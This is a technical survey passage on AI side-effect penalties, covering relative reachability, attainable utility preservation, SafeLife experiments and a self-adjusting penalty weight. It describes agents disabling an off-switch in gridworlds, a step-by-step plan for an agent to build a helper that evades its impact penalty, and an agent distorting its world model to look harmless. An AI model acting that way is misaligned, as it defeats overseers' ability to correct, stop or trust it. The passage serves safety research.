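To calculate relative reachability exactly, the agent needs $R(x;y)$ for every pair of states. The Q-learning agents built up a table of these values as they moved between states. At first they treated every state as unreachable from every other. Whenever an agent moved from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, it updated the entry for each pair $x$ and $y$ where $x$ was known to lead to $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$ was known to lead to $y$. This shortest-path calculation assumes that actions are deterministic.

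The reachability table grows with the square of the number of states, which *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) gives as a reason the method is hard to scale. Twenty vases, each intact or broken, give about a million states and a trillion pairs, even without counting the agent's position. A further difficulty is that the inaction baselines need a simulator. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact measure isn't practical beyond gridworlds.

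They suggest using a sample of representative states, or learning a set of policies that each lead somewhere different. They also define a looser measure of reachability for large worlds, where the agent may never return to exactly the same state but can reach a very similar one. If $\delta$ is the distance between the current state and the target, a policy earns $e^{-\delta}$ at each step, which is 1 for an exact match and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. With this measure, a scratch on the floor doesn't make every scratch-free state count as unreachable. However, someone has to choose the distance, and so decide whether a cracked vase is close to a whole one.

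*Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) proposes a substitute that takes less computation because it avoids the comparison of all pairs. It uses a learned quantity called the h-potential, which rises when the agent goes through a transition that is hard to reverse. The agent is penalized for each rise, while reversible steps carry no penalty on average. But the penalty has no baseline, so it would presumably also penalize the agent when a customer eats the sushi.

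Discounted reachability also has a smaller flaw. It considers only the time needed to reach a state, so a state one step away counts as almost fully reachable even if that step would be disastrous.

### Tasks that might come later

Krakovna admitted on AXRP that relative reachability was at first a formula that seemed right, without much of an argument behind it. The 2020 paper tries to supply that argument, saying that side effects matter because people will probably want other things done in the same place afterwards. An agent that breaks the vase while crossing the room can't later put flowers in it for a dinner party. The breakage wouldn't matter if nobody would ever use the room again.

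Krakovna and colleagues therefore reward the agent for remaining able to do possible later tasks. Each future task $i$ is to reach some goal state, and $F(i)$ is the probability of being given that task. They make all goal states equally likely. The extra reward in state $s$ is

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

where $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the best policy for task $i$ needs from $s$. The factor $D(s)$ is 1 if the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ otherwise, as if the current task had a chance of $1-\gamma$ of ending at each step. The expectation is just the reachability of the goal, so the agent earns more the more states it can still get to. Rewarding only the ability to return to the starting state is a special case, with a single future task.

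On its own, this reward leads the agent to interfere. Suppose a world has two states, one with the sushi on the belt and one with the sushi eaten, and eating it can't be undone. By default, the customer eats it. If the agent blocks the customer, both future tasks remain possible. Blocking earns more reward unless the "eaten" task is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as likely as the other, which is a hundred times at $\gamma = 0.99$.

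The remedy is an imaginary second agent, the reference agent. To work out the extra reward after $T$ steps:

1. Run the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, from the start for $T$ steps. This gives the reference agent's state $s'$.
2. Draw a future task and imagine both agents heading for its goal as fast as they can, the real one from $s$ and the reference agent from $s'$.
3. Pay the reward only when both have arrived. Whichever gets there first has to wait.

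The expectation in the formula becomes $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\, N_i(s'))}]$. If the agent is two steps from a goal and the reference agent is five, the task counts as five steps away, so the agent gains nothing by being closer than the baseline. If the customer has eaten the sushi in the reference agent's world, the reference agent never completes any task that involves the sushi, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it.

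In a deterministic world, this provably removes interference. The larger of the two numbers is never less than $N_i(s')$, so no policy can collect more than $\gamma^{N_i(s')}$ for a task. An agent that follows the baseline collects exactly that, because it is in the same state as the reference agent. An agent without a task of its own therefore can't do better than follow the baseline.

Determinism also makes the link with relative reachability exact. If the agent needs $n$ steps and the reference agent $n'$, then

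$$\gamma^{\max(n,n')} = \gamma^{n'} - \max\big(\gamma^{n'} - \gamma^{n},\, 0\big)$$

The last term, averaged over goals, is the relative reachability penalty. The agent can't change $\gamma^{n'}$, because it depends only on the baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. Rewarding the left side is therefore equivalent to penalising the loss, apart from the lower weight $1-\gamma$ on steps before the task ends. This equivalence fails with the stepwise baseline, because the agent's earlier actions also affect $n'$, and the agent could again gain by saving the sushi.

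The proof does not hold when there are chance events. Suppose again that a person has a 10 per cent chance of knocking over a vase, and that the method simulates chance events in the reference agent's world independently. If the agent does nothing, the vase survives in both worlds with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. If the agent stops the person, this probability rises to 0.9, so tasks that need the vase are worth more to an agent that interferes.

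### Coins, boxes and memory

The experiments again used gridworlds. They included the box test, a vase standing on the shortest path, and a puzzle called Soko-coin, in which the agent collects two or three coins with an equal number of boxes in the way. Coins disappear when collected, so the task requires irreversible changes, as in the omelette problem. The agent can save time by pushing boxes into places they can't be moved out of, and each such box counts as a side effect. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode.

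| Extra reward | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding the agent for being able to return to the start works for the vase, which the agent can walk round. In Soko-coin, the agent loses this reward once it collects the first coin, and then treats the boxes exactly as an agent with no extra reward does. The future-task agent goes round the boxes because a later task might involve moving them. Adding the reference agent made no difference to these figures because nothing in these worlds changes unless the agent acts.

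Krakovna and colleagues relaxed two of the earlier requirements. They chose $\beta$ without using a hidden score, by setting it to the highest value that still let the agent finish its task. For the network version, they accepted 90 per cent of the full task reward. They also got similar results when they estimated the effect of doing nothing from the agent's own experience instead of from a perfect model.

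The exact method ran out of memory with three boxes, even though it drew only ten future tasks at a time. The neural network needs no table because it estimates how reachable a goal state is from the current state. It learned from a store of only 100 states. With the network, the agent left about one box stuck per episode, compared with three for the unpenalised agent. That is a real improvement, but the network and the world were both very small, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would do in a house.

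### Empowerment

An older measure of options is empowerment, which dates from 2005. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, defines it as the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions $A$ could carry about the state $S'$ that follows:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(S'; A \mid s)$$

The mutual information $I$ is the number of bits that someone learns about the outcome by being told the action, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. An agent whose actions make no difference has zero empowerment. In a deterministic world, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in the time allowed.

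In the room of vases, if $k$ of the $n$ vases are broken and the agent has enough time to break the rest, it can reach $2^{n-k}$ states, so its empowerment is $n-k$ bits. Each breakage lowers its empowerment by one bit, so the total loss is proportional to the number of vases broken, unlike the loss measured by relative reachability.

But empowerment counts reachable states without regard to which ones they are. Suppose the second of two vases would break by default, but the agent saves it and breaks the first. Either way, one vase is left and two states are reachable, so empowerment is one bit and a penalty on lost empowerment is zero. Relative reachability compares the states one by one, and Krakovna and colleagues calculate a penalty of 1/4 for this case, because the state with only the first vase whole is no longer reachable. In another of their examples, an agent replaces the sushi on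 a conveyor belt with a vase. It gives up one set of options and keeps another of the same size, so a penalty on lost empowerment could fail to penalize the loss of the vase.

Using empowerment directly as a reward causes other problems. An agent that maximises it avoids breaking things but also takes the customer's sushi away, and Krakovna and colleagues didn't see how to define a version without this incentive. Minimising empowerment to limit the agent's influence isn't safe either. Leike and colleagues note that low empowerment isn't the same as low impact and can create perverse incentives.

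More recent research applies empowerment to people's options instead of the agent's. This is appealing because, as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) explains, an assistant can help someone reach more possible futures without inferring what the person wants. According to *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), a 2020 proposal for such an assistant used the diversity of the final states a person could reach as a proxy for empowerment. A diversity score likely has the same weakness as a count, because it may not change if the assistant removes the one option a person cared about and adds another just as different from the rest.

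## Impact as a change in what can still be achieved

Counting reachable states does not measure how much each one matters. Turner and colleagues measure impact in rewards instead. They give the agent extra, "auxiliary" reward functions and ask how much reward it could still collect under each one if it pursued that one alone. This amount is the agent's attainable utility for that reward function. An action has a large impact if it changes many of these amounts. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises the agent for such changes.

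The penalty compares an action $a$ with the no-op, written $\varnothing$:

$$\text{penalty}(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

Here $N$ is the number of auxiliary reward functions, and $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent can expect to collect under the $i$-th function if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. At each step the agent receives its task reward minus $\lambda$ times the penalty, where $\lambda$ weights the penalty as $\beta$ does in the earlier formulas.

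Suppose an office robot has two auxiliary reward functions, one for sorting parcels and one for tending the plants. If it does nothing for a step, it could later collect 10 from the parcels or 6 from the plants. If it takes a shortcut that crushes most of the plants, it could still collect 10 from the parcels but only 2 from the plants. The differences are 0 and 4, so the penalty is their average, 2. Now suppose the robot instead picks up a master key that would let it sort parcels faster, and the values become 14 and 6. The differences are 4 and 0, and the penalty is again 2, because the formula counts a gain in ability the same as an equal loss.

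In 2019, Turner and colleagues summed the differences instead of averaging them, and divided the sum by the total the agent could collect after a no-op. Either action would then receive a penalty of 4/16, or 0.25. The division stops the penalty from growing just because the auxiliary rewards are on a larger scale.

The auxiliary functions don't have to resemble what people want. Turner and colleagues describe a designer who writes a reward function, watches what the agent does and repeatedly rewrites the function after mistakes. A correction comes too late if the agent has already broken the equipment that the corrected task needs. Nobody knows in advance what the corrected reward will be, but many of the agent's abilities increase or decrease together. Spilled paint, for example, hinders every goal that needs a clean floor. An agent that stays able to pursue arbitrary goals therefore probably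 stays able to pursue the right one, although researchers disagree about how much a measure of impact must depend on human values.

Relative reachability is a special case of this approach in which each auxiliary function rewards only one state and the penalty counts only losses.

An action that the agent can quickly undo costs little. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, which Turner wrote with Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli, proves this for auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1. If the agent can be sure of getting from either of two states to the other within $k$ steps, its attainable utility in the two states differs by at most

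$$\frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.97$ and $k = 2$, this is 1.97. An irreversible change can make a difference of up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, or about 33, which is roughly seventeen times as large.

### Why gaining an ability costs something

The measure penalizes gains in ability, even though nobody minds if the agent becomes better at what people want, because this discourages the agent from avoiding being stopped. The designer has to be able to stop the agent to make each correction in the series, and an agent that avoids being stopped gains abilities compared with one that doesn't.

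Turner and colleagues tested this in their off-switch gridworld, where the agent can't reach its goal without disabling the switch. The best outcome is therefore for the agent to leave the switch alone and not finish the task.

After a shutdown the agent can collect no reward, so all its auxiliary values are zero. Suppose they would be 10 and 6 if it stayed on. Disabling the switch lowers neither value compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone is 0. A penalty that averages the absolute differences, 10 and 6, is 8. This assumes that an inaction rollout extends the comparison as far as the shutdown.

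The agent with losses-only relative reachability and the inaction baseline disabled the switch, as in the tests by Krakovna and colleagues. An agent with a losses-only version of attainable utility and the stepwise baseline also disabled it, so changing from the inaction baseline to the stepwise one doesn't remove the fault. When the penalty also counted gains, the agent left the switch alone with either baseline.

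The same rule discourages the agent from switching itself off. If nobody was going to shut it down, switching itself off lowers its values from 10 and 6 to zero, and the penalty is again 8.

However, the formula treats a supervisor's off-switch and an accident alike. It also penalizes a robot for stepping out of the way of a falling shelf, because the robot keeps abilities that it would have lost by standing still. To treat the two cases differently, the agent would need to know who or what was about to stop it.

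### Five small worlds

The off-switch world was one of five gridworlds in the 2019 paper. In the other four, the agent could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person pacing back and forth, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or block a pallet on its way to a worker. In the table, "yes" means the agent achieved the best outcome in that world. The first row shows the full method, which uses the stepwise baseline, rollouts and a penalty on both gains and losses.

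| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, full method | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Learned, without rollouts | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
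| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The agent without a penalty did well in the last two worlds because they test for faults that only a penalty creates.

Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains. The experiments therefore support those two choices more than they support measuring impact in rewards. Attainable utility has a clearer advantage in that it requires less computation. The agent learns one Q-function for each auxiliary reward, whereas relative reachability needs a reachability value for every pair of states.

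The agent in the second row learned its Q-values by trial over 6,000 episodes. It had 30 auxiliary reward functions, each giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues varied this number and found that five were enough to discourage side effects. They would have expected to need an enormous number if attainable utilities were unrelated, since few would discourage side effects by chance. This is some evidence that abilities rise and fall together, but the worlds were tiny. When a state consists of little more than the positions of an agent and a crate, almost any random reward function depends on where the crate can go.

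With a low discount factor $\gamma$, the auxiliary values depend mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so even moving around incurs a large penalty. The best $\gamma$ in the crate world was about 0.996.

In the simulated world with the pacing person, bumping into the person removes them from the grid, which changes the states the agent can reach and so what it can collect. The agent avoids the person for the same reason it keeps the crate out of the corner, and the calculation doesn't include the person's own interests.

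### A larger test

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much harder environment for research on side effects. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three living neighbours dies. Under these rules, a small disturbance can cause a large one some distance away. The SafeLife agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy living cells next to it. Some levels also contain spawners, which produce new living cells at random.

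The agent earns points for creating cells on marked squares or for removing red ones. Its reward doesn't depend on the green patterns nearby, so a careless agent tends to damage them. Wainwright and Eckersley score this damage by comparing where the green cells end up with where they would have been if the agent had done nothing. Moving a cell a short way adds little to the score, while destroying it adds as much as moving it a very long way. Levels with chance events have no single inaction state to compare with, so they average over 1,000 later states with the agent's actions and 1,000 without. They intended this score only for testing, because an agent trained on it would learn to protect green cells in particular.

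Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried attainable utility preservation here in 2020. SafeLife has billions of states, too many to give each one a random reward and learn the Q-values in a table. They used a single auxiliary reward, which they produced in three stages:

1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each view of the grid into one number. That number became the auxiliary reward.
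2. For the next million steps, a second network learned the Q-values for this reward.
3. For the last 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on its real task with the penalty switched on.

The auxiliary reward was not chosen to relate to green cells. The table compares the results with those of an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
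| Create cells, with random spawners | 111% | 39% |
| Create cells, easy version | higher | 28% |
| Create cells, more green patterns | lower | 63% |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% |

The result with spawners is the most impressive, because the world there keeps changing without the agent. The researchers also trained an agent with a simple penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value. On the spawner task, that agent wandered about and usually earned nothing. On the two tasks in the lower rows, where nothing moved by itself, the simple penalty reduced side effects more than attainable utility did, but the agent earned less.

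The figure of 28 per cent for the easy version needs some caution, because the researchers tuned their settings on this task. In a second set of runs with the default settings, the penalised agent caused just over half of the ordinary agent's side effects while earning 98 per cent of its reward. In the main comparison, the researchers also tested every agent on the same eight levels it had trained on. When they varied the number of levels in the second set of runs, side effects tended to increase with more levels, but even the agent with the worst version of the penalty caused fewer than the ordinary agent.

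The researchers couldn't explain why one auxiliary reward was enough. In the gridworlds, using more auxiliary rewards reduced side effects, but in SafeLife the results with four or eight were poor. They also noticed that the agent learned faster once the penalty began, and suspected that the penalty was guiding it towards the task. If so, part of the gain in reward didn't come from avoiding impact. When they replaced the learned number with a random combination of the pixels, the penalty removed about half of the side effects on the task with spawners but few on the others.

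The method itself has two limitations. The penalty changes the policy the agent ends up with, so the agent can still make serious mistakes while learning. The agent may also cause damage so far away that its own auxiliary values hardly change.

### A helper outside the penalty

The auxiliary values describe what one agent could achieve. If that agent builds a second one, the penalty doesn't directly count what the second one can do. Several online posts developed this into an objection in early 2020. One of them, *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, points out that a powerful helper has many ways to hold the first agent's expected rewards steady and so keep the penalty very low. With the stepwise baseline, the plan could go as follows:

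1. The agent writes a program for the helper. If the first agent ever starts to pursue an auxiliary reward, the helper takes itself apart. Otherwise it pursues the main task without any penalty.
2. The agent builds the helper around this program. Each auxiliary value assumes that the agent will pursue that reward from the next step on, in which case the helper disappears. The office robot could then still collect 10 from the parcels or 6 from the plants, the same as after a no-op, so the penalty for building the helper is zero.
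3. From then on, the agent takes only no-ops. With this baseline a no-op never incurs a penalty, whatever the helper does.

The helper's promise depends on a change of plan that never happens. Inaction rollouts make this trick harder because the simulated future, like the real one, consists of no-ops, so the helper has to keep the agent's auxiliary values steady throughout the rollout.

Under the inaction baseline, this restriction covers the whole episode but still applies only to what the first agent could do. Suppose one auxiliary reward is for holding the master key. The robot incurs a penalty for going near the key cabinet, because from there it could take the key sooner. A helper that ignores the robot's orders can walk past the cabinet without incurring the penalty, as long as it never takes the key, because its movement doesn't change how soon the robot could have the key.

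Penalties on losses are less vulnerable to this objection with the inaction baseline. If the robot gives its legs to a helper that it can't command, it loses abilities and is penalized for the loss. It can avoid the penalty by keeping the helper under its control, but then it really does keep its options. The objection is therefore more serious for attainable utility, which penalizes gains in order to limit the agent's power, than for relative reachability.

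One reply is that building the helper would incur a large penalty, because a machine that could serve any goal would raise all the auxiliary values at once. The agent might avoid this by finalizing the helper's program before adding its legs, so that the agent never owns a general-purpose machine. A large set of auxiliary rewards also makes the helper harder to design, but the helper can observe which reward the agent has turned to, so it has to balance only one at a time.

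Another idea is to include the helper's abilities in the penalty. This requires a rule for recognising a helper, which is difficult to write. A cart that can only roll straight ahead may have been built to carry out a plan, yet it makes no more choices than a boulder rolling down a hill. A rule that covered everything that can pursue goals would also cover people, and the agent might then have a reason to stop them from becoming more capable.

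A third reply is to make the agent's own task reward the only auxiliary reward. The agent is then penalized for becoming better able to do its task than it would be after a no-op. A helper that cancelled this penalty would have to hold back the agent's ability to do its task, so the agent would gain little by building one. The designer has to leave the reward earned at the current step out of the comparison, because otherwise the agent is penalized for doing its task. But this version gives up much of the original purpose, because breaking a vase that has no bearing on the task leaves the task's attainable utility unchanged and so isn't penalized. The early tests of this version also seem to have covered only the off-switch world.

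People worked out the examples of such helpers by hand in small gridworlds, and the examples don't show how easily a trained agent would find the same plan. The agents in the experiments above had no way to build a helper. But an agent on a computer that is allowed to start other programs may be able to create one with a single command.

### How heavy the penalty should be

Even a perfect measure of impact has to be weighted against the task reward, and the weight $\lambda$ has no natural unit. If the designer multiplies the task reward by 50, $\lambda$ has to be 50 times as large to produce the same behaviour.

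In the gridworlds that Turner and colleagues used in 2019, reaching the goal ends the episode, and after that the agent can collect no auxiliary reward. The sum of the differences then equals the number they divide it by, so the penalty is exactly 1. A goal worth 1 point therefore brings the agent $1-\lambda$, which is 0.33 at their usual setting of 0.67. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the agent never goes to the goal. In the crate world, the agent still causes side effects when $\lambda$ is small. Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer could start with a high value and lower it until the agent does something useful, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough.

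In SafeLife, the researchers raised $\lambda$ gradually during training, from 0.001 to 0.1. An agent that faces the full penalty before it has learned its task may settle on doing nothing. With a final value of 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and with higher values it stopped moving entirely.

A later design, in Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), ranks five parts of the agent's objective: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch accessible, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. The low-impact part extends attainable utility preservation to an agent that can't observe the whole state and has to act on its beliefs. Each part has a weight, and the gaps between the weights are large enough that a lower part can't outweigh a higher one. With such a ranking, nobody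 has to decide how much task reward a given impact is worth. But if low impact always ranks above the task, even a trivial impact could keep the agent from doing the task, unless the design tolerates small differences.

Designers cannot use any of these procedures to predict how much damage to expect at a given weight. For example, a designer who lowers $\lambda$ until the robot sorts the parcels may still not know how many plants it will crush in a month.

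### A weight that adjusts itself

In May 2026, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati proposed a method that starts from a tolerated rate of damage and lets the agent's record determine the weight. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* keeps the form of the attainable utility penalty but replaces the Q-values with scores from reviewers. A reviewer can be a small language model, a simple program or anything else that gives an action a number. Each of the $N$ reviewers scores each candidate action $a$ and a cautious baseline action $a_0$, and the penalty adds up the differences:

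$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

The agent scores the usefulness of each action as $U(s,a)$ and takes the action with the highest $U(s,a) - \lambda_t\,\Delta(s,a)$. Suppose the baseline action has a usefulness of 5 and no penalty, and another action has a usefulness of 8 and a penalty of 6. The agent takes the second action as long as $\lambda_t$ is below 0.5. This penalty is applied to a finished agent and computed for every candidate action before the agent acts, whereas the gridworld agents learned their penalties in training.

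Because the penalty uses an absolute value, it also applies to an action that every reviewer rates as safer than the baseline. This made sense for the off-switch, but it is harder to justify when the scores are judgements of safety.

After each action, the system observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, where 0 means that nothing bad happened, and updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

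Here $\alpha$ is the average loss the designer will tolerate and $\eta$ is the step size. If both are 0.1, an action with a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.09 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.01. Nine harmless actions cancel one harmful one, so the weight stays level when one action in ten does harm.

This leads to a bound on the average loss over the first $t+1$ steps:

$$\text{average loss} \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{\bar\lambda + \eta - \lambda_0}{\eta\,(t+1)}$$

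The weight $\bar\lambda$ is so high that the agent always takes the baseline action. Summing the updates shows that the average loss equals $\alpha + (\lambda_{t+1}-\lambda_0)/(\eta(t+1))$, so it can stay well above the target only if the weight keeps increasing. But once the weight reaches $\bar\lambda$, the agent takes only the baseline action, so the loss is zero and the weight decreases. The weight therefore never exceeds $\bar\lambda + \eta$, and substituting this for $\lambda_{t+1}$ gives the bound.

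The result doesn't depend on how likely different situations are, and it holds even if an opponent chooses them. It does depend on several other conditions:

- The baseline action must be available and harmless in every state.
- The system must observe the true loss after each action.
- At least one reviewer must score each alternative differently from the baseline, or no weight could rule it out.
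- The numbers of states and actions must be finite, and the starting weight must be no higher than $\bar\lambda + \eta$.

Overman and Bayati show what happens when the observations are worse than this. If reports of losses arrive up to $D$ steps late, the bound grows by $D/(t+1)$, which shrinks over time. The effect of random errors that average out to zero also shrinks, but a consistent error persists. If a judge always reports losses as 0.05 lower than they are, the true average can stay 0.05 above the target indefinitely.

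With poor reviewers, the penalty needs a larger weight to exclude every harmful action. Suppose no action is more than 3 points more useful than the baseline. If every harmful action has a penalty of at least 6, a weight of 0.5 is enough to exclude them all. If the reviewers barely notice the harm and the penalty may be as low as 0.1, the weight has to be 30, which will probably exclude many harmless actions as well.

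The main test without an adversary used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games in which the player often has to choose between success and decent behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each move was, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed the moves for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The games have no option to do nothing, so the baseline was the move with the fewest violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that minimum. The table shows averages over ten 100-step runs of the game *Hero of Kendrickstone*.

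| Agent | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline move | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With a target of 10 per cent, the agent committed about half as many violations as without a penalty and kept most of its reward. The rewards varied by about 8 points from run to run, so the gap between rewards of 49 and 54 may be partly chance. The agent slightly missed the strictest target, and Overman and Bayati think 100 steps were too few for the early losses to average out.

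The proof alone guarantees much less over so short a run. If $\bar\lambda$ were 1 and the weight started at 0, as it did here, the bound for a target of 10 per cent would be 21 per cent after 100 steps, hardly better than with no penalty. After 1,000 steps it would be 11.1 per cent.

Sonnet 4.5 also counted the violations, and those counts determined both the loss and the baseline move. The experiment therefore shows that the method can hold a measured rate near its target, but an error in the measurement would affect both the safeguard and its test. In a second experiment, on 300 software-repair tasks, the rate of unsafe choices also stayed close to or below each target, though the agent solved fewer tasks than without oversight.

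Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method doesn't suit very rare catastrophes, because it controls only a long-run average. The weight rises only after harm has happened, which is too late if the first harmful action is a disaster. Losses are capped at 1, so even a disaster can't raise the weight by more than $\eta$ in a single update. During a long safe period, the weight falls a little after every action, so the agent gradually becomes less cautious. Under the basic rule, the weight can fall below zero, and the agent would then favour actions on which the reviewers' scores differ most from the baseline. A designer can prevent this by stopping the weight at zero, but once the weight reaches zero, the agent ignores the reviewers until something goes wrong.

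## Can impact be defined without human values?

Relative reachability and attainable utility were both proposed in the hope that a designer could limit an agent's impact without first working out what people want. That hope depends on an argument with three premises. Let $I(p)$ be the impact score of a plan $p$, and let $L$ be the highest score the designer allows.

1. A program can calculate $I(p)$ without knowing anything about human preferences.
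2. Every catastrophic plan scores above $L$.
3. Enough useful plans score $L$ or below.

If all three premises are true, an agent that keeps to the limit can't cause a catastrophe but can still do useful work. The second and third premises are each easy to satisfy alone. A measure that scores every plan above the limit rules out all catastrophes, and one that scores every plan at zero permits all useful work. Finding a measure that does both is much harder, especially if it can't use information about which plans people would like.

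### The case for a neutral measure

On the AXRP podcast, Krakovna described research on side effects as "minimalistic value alignment". Human values are complicated, but a simple rule such as "have a low impact" might cover most of what people want an agent to avoid. Krakovna's example was an agent that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole earth into them. A working limit on the agent's impact would prevent this, though the agent might still fail to do what its designer wanted.

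Alexander Turner (TurnTrout) argued in a series of posts finished in 2020 that an impact measure might stop a powerful agent with a flawed objective from ruining things "without assuming anything about the objective". In an earlier post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, he looked forward to highly intelligent agents with the wrong goals that "do small (bad) things instead of big (bad) things". Independence from the objective matters because designers want the impact measure to limit the harm when they have got the goal wrong. If they learned both the goal and the impact measure from the same data about human values, one mistake in the data could spoil both.

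The most precise reason for thinking such a measure possible comes from Arbital's *Safe impact measure*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment. The score doesn't have to equal the harm a plan does to the things people care about. It only has to be an upper bound on that harm. If $H(p)$ is the harm and there is some constant $c$ such that

$$H(p) \le c \cdot I(p) \quad \text{for every plan } p,$$

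then a limit of $L$ on the score keeps the harm at or below $cL$, even though nobody has described $H$. Arbital adds a thought experiment about aliens whose minds work quite differently from ours. It seems easy to imagine them devising an impact measure that people would also regard as safe, which suggests that the measure needn't contain specifically human values.

### What the score counts

Someone still has to decide what goes into the score. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose two reactions each make 10 points' worth of product, but one releases a tonne of toxic waste and the other releases five tonnes of oxygen. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per tonne, the first scores $10 - \lambda$ and the second $10 - 5\lambda$. The toxic reaction scores higher for any positive $\lambda$, so the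 system chooses it when $\lambda$ is below 10 and shuts the plant down when $\lambda$ is above 10.

The same penalty discourages good side effects. If the system found a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost, Lindner and colleagues would want it to do so, but the penalty would give it a reason not to.

Mass is an especially crude measure of impact, but a more general physical measure can be worse. Naiff and Goel describe an AI system that detects that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, so that in a billion years the planets' orbits will be noticeably different. Killing everyone on Earth would displace far less matter, so by that measure its impact would be trivial in comparison.

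Armstrong and Levinstein described the world with billions of features to try to avoid choosing what matters. In Naiff and Goel's summary, these could include the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. The agent estimates how its plan would affect each feature and tries to keep them all close to the baseline. This is a sensible way to catch harm that nobody foresaw, since a large disaster would probably disturb many of the features. But to add up or compare the differences, someone has to decide how large a change in Dhaka's air pressure counts as much as a one per cent fall in Shanghai's closing price.

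Turner proposes measuring impact by changes in an agent's ability to achieve goals, rather than by changes in the state of the world. He argues that people find an event important when it changes their ability to get what they want, and that theories based on physical change add nothing to this explanation. The designer must then choose a set of auxiliary goals. If the goals are random and the agent's description of an office is detailed enough, most of them will concern dust and air currents, so breaking a vase will hardly affect the agent's average ability to achieve them. Choosing goals about furniture instead would reintroduce human values. Random goals are better at detecting a large gain in power, because an agent that controls the building is also more able to achieve goals about dust.

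On the AXRP podcast, Krakovna agreed with the researcher Rohin Shah that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and free of human values. She cited Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds losing ordinary water, but people may mind a great deal if the water was special in some way. The two spills are almost the same physically, so the measure needs to include some information about what people wanted the water for.

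However, Krakovna thought an impact penalty could be worthwhile even if its measure of impact wasn't neutral. Human preferences could determine how the measure describes the world, as well as the weights it gives to states. A separate term for low impact might also be easier for people to inspect than a single learned reward for everything.

### Harm that scores low

The second premise can fail because a small physical change can have serious consequences. If a hospital's software agent moves a decimal point in a prescription, it changes a few bits in a database and may kill the patient. A limit on physical change low enough to prevent this would also prevent nearly everything else the agent does.

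If the score includes later consequences, a patient's death counts for much more than a few changed bits, but only if the agent predicts the death. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent calculates impact from its own model of the world, which is always imperfect. As the agent revises this model, the score may stop matching what people would call a large impact. The agent also has an incentive to distort its model so that its plans appear harmless.

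Harm can also build up in small steps. If the limit is 1 for each action, an agent can take a thousand actions that each score 0.9, for a total of 900, without breaking the limit. A limit on the total would prevent this, but it would also eventually stop a useful agent. With a total limit of 10, a delivery robot whose trips each score 0.01 would have to stop after a thousand trips. The designer could reset the total every morning, but the agent could then spread the harm over several days.

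Arbital's standard for a very capable agent is that, even if it suddenly gained perfect control over every particle in the universe, it should be unable to greatly influence the future without getting a high impact score. The test is this extreme because an agent searching for the best plan within the impact limit will tend to find any gap in the measure. Attainable utility fails the test if the agent can build a helper that holds the agent's auxiliary values steady.

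### Useful work that scores high

A useless measure, such as a count of affected particles, can easily satisfy Arbital's upper bound. A one-gram weight on Earth accelerates the Moon towards it by about $4 \times 10^{-31}$ metres per second squared, so every action affects every particle within reach of its gravity. This count would give every plan an enormous score, and the agent could do nothing. Arbital therefore also requires a safe measure to avoid too many false alarms.

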